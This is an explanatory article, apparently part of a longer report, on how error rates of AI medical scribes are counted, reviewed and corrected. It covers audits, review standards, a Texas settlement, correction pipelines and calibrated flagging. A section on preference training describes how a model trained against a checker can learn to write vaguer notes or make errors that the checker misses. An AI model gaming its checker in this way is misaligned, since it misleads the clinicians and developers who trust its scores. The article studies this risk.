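Evidence links, a related aid, show where each statement came from without indicating whether it is right. The Becker's article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a New York health system that adopted them after a pilot with 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians reviewing them found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The lead researcher, William Small, attributes the risk of missing such errors to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output.

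Every fact in the system's AI summaries now links to the clinical note it came from. This should make checking quicker for a clinician who already doubts a statement. The links may not help a clinician who has no doubts, because a statement with a source attached looks more trustworthy than one without. A model could also link an invented fact to a real note on the same subject.

According to Becker's, NYU Langone plans a randomized trial that will give the summary tool to some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they spend. That design will measure the effect of the whole tool. To find out whether the links help, the trial would need a third group that gets the same summaries without the links.

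## What does a hallucination rate mean when the counting method can change it?

A list of unsupported facts helps a clinician correct one note, but a hospital choosing an AI scribe wants a figure that covers thousands of notes. It usually gets a hallucination rate, which depends heavily on the unit being counted.

Suppose a scribe gets 1% of its facts wrong, and its errors are independent of one another. For a stretch of text with n facts and an error rate of p per fact, the chance of at least one error is:

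1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Unit | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Fact | 1% |
| Sentence with 2 facts | 2% |
| Note with 40 facts | 33% |
| Note with 120 facts | 70% |

All four rows describe the same scribe, so its vendor could accurately advertise a hallucination rate of 1% while a critic accurately reports 70%.

A reader can't convert a rate per fact into a rate per note without knowing how the errors are spread across notes, and real errors tend to cluster. Suppose 100 notes with 40 facts each contain 40 errors in total, a rate of 1% per fact. About 33% of the notes would contain an error if the errors were spread at random, but only 10% would if ten notes had four errors each.

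### A rate per sentence

The 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues published is a rate per sentence. The notes reviewed for the study had about 29 sentences each. If the hallucinations were independent, about 35% of the notes would have at least one. The share would reach its maximum of 42% if every error were in a different note, and it would be lower if errors clustered in the same notes. A rate this low could therefore mean that a third of the notes need correcting.

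The study's omission rate has a different denominator from its hallucination rate. It is 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes. Comparing it directly with the hallucination rate of 1.47% makes omissions look a bit over twice as common as hallucinations. But there were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations per note, so omissions were about nine times as common.

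The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments with 25 notes each, so it doesn't describe any one system that a hospital could buy. Most of the experiments tested different prompts and workflows for GPT-4. One had the model extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, and it produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Another used a structured prompt with no extraction step and produced 9.

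Asgari and colleagues also rated the risk of major errors, those that could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They combined the possible harm, from brief upset to the deaths of several patients, with how often such errors occurred per 25 notes. A vendor who wanted a lower hallucination rate could report only the major ones, which made up 0.65% of all sentences. The baseline prompts came from a product of Tortus AI, the researchers' employer.

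They conclude that their best prompts made fewer errors than people do. The human figure comes from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), in which clinicians found an average of over one incorrect statement and almost four omissions per human-written note. But different reviewers counted the errors in the two studies. One "incorrect" statement in the older study was the word "bilious", which the patient never said and the clinician may have written out of habit. A more lenient reviewer might not have counted it as an error.

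Comparing rates within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes, which contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI notes. Fox and colleagues, however, cite a study by another scribe vendor in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters.

### One note in three

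The August 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues uses the note as its unit. Of its 142 consultations, 57 came from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-BENCH. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with deliberate traps. The audit covers three commercial scribes, labeled A, B and C. Scribes B and C received the audio, while Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes for each. This produced 565 notes.

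The count then took three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated how important each candidate was, and the 5,898 with a high or medium rating went forward.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed.

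This left 618 verified errors. At least one of them was in 177 of the notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

That is a failure rate, not a hallucination rate, because it includes omissions and misplaced text. Omissions account for 23.1% of the verified errors and occur in 15.4% of the notes, so between 16% and 31% of the notes must have a failure other than an omission.

The five largest groups cover just over half of the 618. The last row is a small group that shows how far a count of findings can differ from a count of errors:

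| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis stated aloud but missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Patient's history written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 |

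The two middle columns differ because several of the twelve searches could find the same error. Overall, the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors by one method of grouping, and 352 to 529 by another. Duplicate findings don't affect the share of notes, because each note counts once no matter how many times the searches find its error.

The fifth group includes the telephone consultation whose note described an examination of the patient's rash. In an example of invented identity, the recording of the patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave the name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The retracted treatment was a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still). The clinician immediately changed this to a wrist brace, but one note recorded "Thumb spica applied".

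An example from the largest group is more dangerous than any of these. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital where the scribe gets the patient's name from the record. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. The choice of consultations affects the share even more. It was 43.4% for PriMock57, 28.3% for ACI-BENCH, 18.3% for the scripts with traps and 13.5% for the other scripts. A different mix of consultations would have changed the overall share, even with the same products and reviewers.

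The two clinicians who checked samples blind upheld nearly all the verified errors, but they judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors too. Those 13 came from a pool of 1,697 candidates that the models had rated highly important but rejected. If many of the others are also genuine, 31.3% is well below the rate clinicians would find. In a separate check of ten rejected omissions, however, one of the clinicians gave a verdict on eight and agreed with the rejection each time.

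That clinician was Fox, who also designed the study. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so it suits their business to find that error rates depend on the evaluation method. But they used none of the company's commercial products for the count, and they published every prompt and all 618 findings. They withheld the full notes because of the scribes' terms of service, so outsiders can compare the findings only with the transcripts.

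### The same errors under a different instruction

The most important part of the study is an experiment on the review standard. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, this time with a lenient instruction. The earlier, strict instruction was to reject a candidate whenever that was defensible or the model was in doubt. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

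| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the lenient instruction, Claude upheld the same 121 candidates as before and another 902. The share of candidates upheld rose more than eightfold, but the share of notes with at least one upheld error rose only about three and a half times, because each note counts once no matter how many upheld errors it has.

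The choice of model also mattered. Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude. Adding GPT-5.5 to the panel hardly changed the result, because GPT-5.4 rejected most of the candidates on which GPT-5.5 and Claude disagreed. To reproduce a published rate, a reader therefore needs to know both the instruction and the model that followed it.

Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true rate. These notes have no answer key, and the two instructions define an error differently. The strict one excludes real mistakes that someone could defend, while the lenient one includes complaints about style and documentation habits that many clinicians would ignore. Both also miss any error that the twelve searches didn't find, and nobody reviewed the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed.

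The strict figure is good evidence that at least a quarter of these notes contain a fairly clear failure, so it matters more to a hospital worried about patient safety. The lenient figure is closer to the share of notes a fussy reviewer would want to edit, which is nearly all of them, and it might be more useful for estimating how long clinicians will spend on corrections.

Changing the review standard can also change how products compare. Under strict review, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under lenient review it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly for this reason and partly because Scribe A received transcripts instead of audio.

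### Which errors survive a strict review?

Strict review doesn't shrink every category equally. These are the three categories with the highest survival rates in the full audit, and the three with the lowest:

| Kind of error | Candidates | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
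| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can settle the first three by checking the transcript. If the patient said 400 mg and the note has 600 mg, there is little to argue about. The last three require judgement about what belongs in a note or how firmly the clinician meant something, so a reviewer who wants to reject them will usually find a reason.

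This is fairly good news for fact-by-fact checking, because different standards should agree most on invented and altered facts. But the agreement is only relative, since the lenient instruction in the experiment at least doubled the share upheld in every category with 20 or more candidates. The largest change was for misplaced text, from 4.3% to 88.5%.

Errors with a low survival rate can still be serious. One note records a heart tracing as already done when the patient still had to book it. In another, a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. Of the 46 verified findings of these two types, 44 received the highest severity grade. A strict count understates this kind of error more than any other in the table.

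The standard also affects which error seems most common. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in this audit. If omissions had survived review as often as fabrications did, they would have been the largest class here too. The results look much more alike when omissions are measured as the share of notes that contain one. In a pilot where physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes, 18% of notes had an accidental omission, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. The review methods differed, so the similarity could be partly chance.

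### Two detectors on the same notes

In the scribe vendor's preprint, Bergman and colleagues apply the same idea to a single product, using two detectors chosen for their different sensitivity. The automated reviewer flagged 24.4% of the AI notes, and unaided clinicians flagged 6.2%. If each of the 385 consultations had one AI note, that would be about 94 notes and 24 notes respectively.

The real rate could be between the two figures or outside them. Fox and colleagues gave every reviewer the same candidates, which isolates the effect of the standard. Here, the two detectors probably differed both in what they detected and in what they classified as an error.

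Asking more clinicians may not settle the question. In another 2026 preprint led by Bergman and cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was low, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.24.

Reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one, and vendors rarely volunteer the higher one. The higher figure is about four times the lower, a ratio similar to that in the Augnito study, where the main change was accepting clinical inferences. A buyer who compares one vendor's lower figure with another's higher figure could easily choose the worse product.

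### Less than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarizing hospital patients' records and drafting clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. In September 2024 the company settled with the state of Texas, whose investigators had concluded that its figures were "likely inaccurate", according to the Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

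The figure, as the announcement quotes it, has no unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Assuming 40 facts and 300 words per summary, a rate of exactly 1 per 100,000 would mean:

| Unit | Severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|
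| Summary | 54 |
| Fact | 2,160 |
| Word | 16,200 |

Such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate, whatever the unit. By a standard rule of thumb, if a reviewer checks n items and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 items and find no severe hallucinations. Checking that many facts, with one clinician per fact working at the pace of those in the VeriFact study, would take about 12,000 hours.

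Texas imposed no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. The attorney general's announcement gives no corrected rate, so the case doesn't establish how often the software was wrong.

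The settlement terms, which last five years, are more useful than the accusation. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* explains that when Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate the metric. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks to patients.

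In its defence, Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the industry has no common way to classify the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair point. Asgari and colleagues called 44% of their hallucinations major, while Fox and colleagues graded 77% of their verified errors as critical, after a filter had removed those that seemed unimportant. BN and colleagues counted all errors as high-severity except those about age or sex. But if "severe" has no agreed meaning, a company that advertises a severe hallucination rate has more reason to publish its definition.

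### What a published rate has to state

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind. The lower figure matches the rate per sentence from Asgari and colleagues. Placing it beside a rate per summary makes little sense, and even two rates per summary may have little in common. To make a comparison possible, a published rate should come with:

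- the number of errors and the number of facts, sentences and notes, so that readers can work out more than one rate;
- the definition of an error, including whether omissions and clinical inferences count and how severe an error must be;
- the source that reviewers used, such as the recording, the transcript or the patient's record;
- the exact review instruction, and which clinicians or model versions applied it;
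- the way reviewers searched for errors, and any kinds they didn't look for;
- the product, the date and the mix of consultations;
- a confidence interval that allows for several notes coming from the same consultation.

The rate depends on how severe an error must be to count, which is easy to overlook. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. The rate also depends on which errors reviewers look for. In their own audit, Fox and colleagues didn't look for errors in drug and code terminology or for stigmatizing language, so their results can't show that the three scribes avoid these problems.

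Buyers have some reason to insist on these details. NHS England requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but its guidance doesn't set a standard for measuring it. Two suppliers could therefore both comply with rates that can't be compared.

A hospital would get a more reliable comparison by running the competing products on the same consultations and having the same reviewers check all the notes. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on AI models to search and review their 565 notes, so the checking is affordable. But the sample has to be large enough. Their subset of 115 notes gave a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points. By the usual formula for independent samples, a hospital would need about 350 notes from each product for an 80% chance of detecting a difference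 between rates of 30% and 40%.

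## What can be done with a fact once it is flagged?

Suppose a checker has flagged "the patient has no drug allergies" in the knee note. The scribe could delete or rewrite the statement before the doctor sees it, or show the doctor the flag. The developer could use the flag to train the model, or add it to a total used to compare scribes.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the flag is used. If a doctor reviews the flagged statements, a wrong flag wastes some of the doctor's time. If the AI scribe deletes them automatically, the summary loses a true statement. If the flags are used in training, one wrong flag among thousands of examples may hardly matter.

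### Correcting the note before anyone reads it

uMedSum deletes the facts that an entailment model can't match to the source. Nagar and colleagues recognized that this can remove too much, so the system then puts missing content back. It picks out key sentences in the source and uses embeddings to compare them with key phrases in the summary. If a sentence has no similarity above 0.4, the system inserts it wherever it fits the surrounding text best.

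The correction made notes more faithful but less like the ones clinicians write. On ACI-BENCH, with GPT-4 and example notes in the prompt, the average entailment score rose from 0.77 to 0.91, while ROUGE fell from 0.56 to 0.44. ROUGE may have fallen partly because the correction inserts spoken sentences into a clinical note.

Across three datasets, uMedSum scored 11.8% higher than the previous best method on measures that need no reference summary. One of these measures, the entailment score, resembles the test uMedSum uses to delete facts. Nagar and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods without that score, and uMedSum still came first. But that ranking still used SummaC, a measure that also relies on entailment.

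Two orthopaedic surgeons also compared summaries of radiology reports. In difficult cases, where a summary had invented or missing content, they preferred uMedSum 46% of the time and the older method 8%. The published percentages fit 13 judgements, with 6 for uMedSum, 1 for the older method and 6 undecided or tied, so the sample may have been tiny.

Rewriting can fix errors that deletion can't. If the knee note said "left knee" instead of "right knee", deleting "left" would lose the side, but a rewrite could correct it. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that rewrites summaries in rounds. It shortens the source to its most relevant sentences, drafts a summary from them and checks each sentence of the draft. One check measures how much the model's attention (the weights that control which words influence the next one) fell on the source. The other uses a prompt to check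 whether the source explicitly states the content. The model then rewrites the flagged sentences, and the system checks them again.

In one example, according to the source, the patient had been well until 10 days earlier, but the draft described a "10-year-old male". The prompt detected the error.

The loop can stop when a round produces no newly flagged sentences, so a flagged sentence can stay in the final summary if a rewrite fails and leaves it unchanged. The rewriting step also works from the shortened source, which may lack the evidence needed for a correction.

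Human raters found much less hallucination in AgenticSum's summaries than in uncorrected drafts. On a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), the drafts averaged between 3.7 and 4.1, and AgenticSum's summaries averaged about 2. But all 23 raters judged the same three pairs of summaries, and at most eight raters had a medical degree. When a language model rated summaries from the two full datasets, the improvement over the same base model was much smaller, from 2.11 to 1.88 on hospital notes and from 2.20 to 2.08 on conversations.

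Automatic correction can also hide useful information from the doctor. If the system silently deletes "no drug allergies", the note is more accurate, but the doctor isn't reminded to ask about allergies. Deletion can also remove unsupported statements that are true, such as the quarter of Llama's unsupported facts that also appeared in physicians' discharge summaries.

### Training on the corrections

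Instead of correcting every note, a developer can train the model to make fewer errors. Preference optimization shows a model pairs of outputs for the same input and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. *Direct preference optimization*, a common version, minimizes this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better summary and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a summary, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model being trained closer to the original.

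An early clinical version, *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023), paired reference summaries with hallucinated ones. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to create the pairs instead. A model writes discharge instructions from an account of the hospital stay, the detector flags unsupported content, and the model revises the draft. The revision becomes the better summary in the pair, and the first draft becomes the worse one.

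Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each text then counted the hallucinations. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Unsupported content | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Training on clinicians' own texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Rewriting without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Rewriting with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
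| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Asking the model to improve its draft without telling it where the errors were didn't reduce the number of errors. Rewriting with a detector removed about a quarter of them, and preference training removed about half. The trained model also needs no detector or rewriting for new texts.

Ordinary training on clinicians' texts nearly doubled the errors. A likely reason is that clinicians know things that aren't in the source. A model that imitates them learns to add such details without the knowledge behind them.

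Preference training removed two thirds of the unsupported content but none of the contradictions. MedCAT, the detector that supplied the training pairs, links medical terms in the source and the summary to standard vocabularies, so it may detect a drug missing from the source more easily than a false statement about a drug the source mentions. But rewriting with MedCAT left only one contradiction, so this limitation can't fully explain the result. The counts are also small enough that chance could account for some of the difference.

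### How a model can learn to say less

The loss has no term for accuracy, so the model learns whatever tends to separate the better summaries from the worse ones. If the better ones are usually shorter, it can learn to write short, vague notes that give a checker little to flag.

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, designed a method called VERI-DPO to prevent this. Llama 3.1 8B writes eight summaries from the same excerpts of a patient's record. A medical model of the same size, trained on clinicians' labels from the VeriFact study, then checks every claim. Each summary gets a score:

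score = s − 3c − 0.5a + 0.25 · min(n, 12)

Here s is the number of supported claims, c the number that the record contradicts, a the number it doesn't address and n the total. The method also subtracts points for repetition and for text outside the summary.

If each fact in the knee note counts as a claim and the checker accepts the diagnosis, the note has eight supported claims and two unaddressed ones, so it scores 8 − 1 + 2.5 = 9.5. A note with only three facts, all supported, scores 3.75. Fact precision would rank the shorter note higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.8 for the knee note.

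VERI-DPO wouldn't pair these two notes anyway, because it requires paired summaries to differ by no more than six claims. It also requires a clear difference in score and limits how many suspected contradictions the better summary can have.

The checker is poor at judging single claims. Only about 29% of its most confident contradiction flags were right, and they caught 18% of the contradictions. A doctor would soon ignore such flags. But in the 1,513 training pairs, the worse summary had an average of 4.8 suspected contradictions, while the better one had 0.5. A difference that large is informative even if many of the individual flags are wrong.

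After training, the model's summaries averaged 2,159 characters, up from 1,855, and contained more supported claims, so the model didn't reduce errors by saying less.

### Why the evaluation needs another checker

Liu and colleagues measured the share of contradicted claims with the checker that had chosen the training pairs, and again with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training:

| Summaries | Training checker | GPT-4o |
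|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Best of eight drafts, chosen by the training checker | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Model trained with VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The training checker measured a drop of 82%, and GPT-4o measured a drop of 45%. A model trained against a checker can improve its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that the checker misses. For example, if the checker always accepts wrong dates, summaries with wrong dates will often be the "better" ones in the training pairs, and the same checker can't reveal the problem afterwards. Part of the gap may also be due to the two checkers receiving different evidence from the record.

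Liu and colleagues also repeated the training without the rules on length, repetition and matching claim counts. The share of claims judged contradicted rose only from 1.3% to 1.6% with the training checker, but from 7.4% to 8.6% with GPT-4o. The summaries also had fewer supported claims, and repetition increased about fivefold. A developer who looked only at the training checker's result could have dropped the rules.

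The gap was even wider on newer records from 1,000 other patients. The share of summaries with at least one contradiction fell from 17.8% to 9.0% when measured by the training checker, but only from 58.5% to 54.4% when measured by GPT-4o.

GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so a second model isn't enough. Two researchers who work on clinical text compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained model for faithfulness 56 times and the original 18 times, and the other 26 judgements were tied or undecided. This suggests the improvement is real, but neither researcher was a practising clinician, so the clinicians' counts in Seethakantha and colleagues' study are stronger evidence in this respect.

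### Flags with an error guarantee

A checker that shows flags to a clinician needs a threshold. *CARE* sets its thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses errors on past documents to limit how often the system misses errors on new ones.

For hallucinations, *CARE* works like this:

1. GPT-5 labels every sentence in a set of past summaries as supported or unsupported.
2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, judges each sentence five times. "Supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the average is the sentence's score.
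3. The system flags every sentence whose score is at or below a threshold.
4. It picks the lowest threshold that meets the condition below, so that it flags as few sentences as possible.

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of past documents, m is the number of those with at least one unflagged hallucination, and α is the risk the hospital accepts. The main tests used an α of 0.15. With the 86 calibration documents from ACI-BENCH, m can be at most 12, because (12 + 1)/(86 + 1) is just under 0.15. The 1 added to m allows for the possibility that the next document contains a missed error.

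If new documents resemble the past ones, calibration keeps the chance that a new summary contains any unflagged hallucination at or below 15%. In tests on five datasets, the average rate was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Without calibration, a majority vote by GPT-5-mini missed at least one hallucination in 18.3% of ACI-BENCH summaries. Calibration lowered this to 12.2%, but about one more sentence was flagged for every two summaries.

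Omissions need two thresholds, because a source sentence counts as an omission only if it is both important and missing from the summary. *CARE* tries pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most. It continues while a statistical test shows that the average share of missed omissions is below 15%, then uses the pair that flags the least among those that passed. The 15% limit holds with 95% confidence. The test needs at least 19 past documents, because even a perfect result on 18 would fall just short of that confidence (0.85¹⁸ = 0.054, which is above 0.05).

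Setting the two thresholds separately isn't safe. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated filter for missing content, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 15% is an average over documents, so it may not hold for a given specialty, patient group or note. It also doesn't measure how many flags are right. A useless checker can meet it by flagging everything. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, flagged 100% of the summary sentences.

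The guarantee also depends on new documents resembling those used for calibration. When the researchers calibrated on short discharge summaries and tested on long ones, 17.5% of the long ones had an unflagged hallucination. A hospital would need to recalibrate if its scribe vendor changed the model, and it might then see many more sentences flagged. *CARE* flagged 14% of the sentences in ACI-BENCH summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B, but it had to flag 62% of those written by GPT-5 to meet the same target.

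A more basic problem is that GPT-5 decided what counted as a hallucination. Two clinicians independently labelled 15 of the ACI-BENCH documents. By GPT-5's labels, one of the 15 had an unflagged hallucination, compared with three (20%) by one clinician's labels and four (27%) by the other's. The sample is very small, however, and the system flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences the clinicians found across all three datasets they labelled.

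GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may miss the same errors because they belong to the same model family. In those ACI-BENCH summaries, GPT-5 accepted 19 sentences that at least one clinician considered hallucinated, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of them a perfect support score. No threshold can catch those 7 without flagging every sentence. The same risk arises when a model checks its own note, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also make the error look correct. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would at least stop shared errors from counting as correct.

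### Too many flags, and what they cost

A worked example in *CARE* gives a sense of the burden of reviewing flags. A 58-year-old man with heart failure sees his doctor after becoming breathless at tennis. The system flags 6 of the summary's 33 sentences. Two are unsupported, including an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report changes, and the other four are false alarms. The system also marks 6 of the conversation's 38 turns as possible omissions, of which 2 are real.

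*CARE* flags an average of 3.7 sentences per ACI-BENCH summary. A doctor with 20 such notes a day would get 74 flags, and at the precision estimated earlier, about 53 of them would be wrong. Checking all 74 at 20 seconds each would take about 25 minutes. Possible omissions would add another 300 marked sentences a day. On long discharge records, the system marks 236 source sentences per document, two thirds of the source, so checking them would save little time over reading the full record.

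Withholding whole summaries when they are doubtful would be worse. On ACI-BENCH, two rules that did this rejected 59% and 84% of the summaries to meet the same target.

Cost is a smaller problem. Writing and checking an ACI-BENCH summary costs about $0.032. The hallucination check accounts for $0.008 of that, and the omission check for most of the rest. A long discharge record costs $0.87. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5-mini as the judge on ACI-BENCH costs about five times as much and produces more flags.

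Token use depends heavily on batching, which means judging several statements in one call. Sending a 1,302-token transcript separately with each of 27 sentences would take about 35,000 tokens for one round of judgements. The hallucination check in *CARE* used about 4,800 tokens per document, so it must have judged many sentences together. But a model may skip or confuse statements in a long batch.

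Small checkers that run locally avoid these fees and keep patient data in the hospital, but they can give clinicians more sentences to review. To reach the same target, AlignScore had to flag 66% of ACI-BENCH summary sentences, and a small entailment model had to flag 48%.

Delay matters most when a doctor wants to sign the note before seeing the next patient. Each rewrite adds another round of detection and writing. Choosing the best of eight drafts requires writing and checking all eight. Preference training moves this work to the development stage, so the doctor waits for only one draft. Flagging can also run in the background before the doctor opens the note.

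### Scoring whole systems

Researchers also use fact checks to compare versions of a documentation system. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, tested one at a hospital in Taiwan. Nurses dictate in a mix of Mandarin and English, speech recognition produces a transcript, and GPT-4o turns it into a structured note. A checker then splits the note into claims and looks for support for each one in a transcript that a person typed from the recording.

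Using the human transcript as the source means that speech recognition errors count as well. It also makes it possible to tell roughly which step causes the errors:

| GPT-4o wrote the note from | Unsupported claims per note, average | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The human transcript | 2.35% | 8.6% |
| Speech recognition trained on nurses' speech | 2.51% | 8.0% |
| Standard speech recognition | 8.98% | 20% |

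Standard speech recognition more than tripled the rate. Once the speech recognition was trained on nurses' speech, its errors added almost nothing to it, so improving the writing step would probably help more than improving speech recognition further.

The average of 2.51% comes from only 26 of the 327 notes, in which about a third of the claims were unsupported on average. A share that high is possible because dictated nursing notes can be very short. The hospital's nurses produced 65,417 notes with the system in August 2025. At the same rate of 26 in 327 notes, about 5,200 of them would have contained an unsupported claim before the nurses reviewed them.

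These figures need some caution because GPT-4o both wrote the notes and checked them. Su and colleagues had senior nurses look at drafts but didn't have anyone formally count the errors, so nobody knows how many GPT-4o missed in its own notes.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues) reduces this risk with a jury of ten models from several developers. A senior doctor chooses three key facts that a patient's discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a change of treatment. For each fact, the models vote on whether the summary includes it and whether the summary contradicts it, and the majority decides.

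The jury agreed well with the majority of seven physicians on whether a fact was present, with a kappa of 0.81 for summaries by GPT-4o. A single physician's average agreement with the other six was 0.67. For summaries by DeepSeek-R1, the jury was only about two points ahead of a single physician. A cheaper jury of three models did about as well as one physician.

Ninety key facts from 30 patients were enough to measure a large difference between systems. GPT-4o included 48% of the facts when it wrote the summary in one step and 65% when it worked through the notes one by one and then checked the result. The jury also caught a summary that described a switch from one blood thinner to another as the start of a new drug, which hid the patient's earlier treatment.

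But like the pipeline that looks for omissions, this check starts from facts the summary should contain, so it would miss an invented allergy unless the allergy contradicted one of the three chosen facts.
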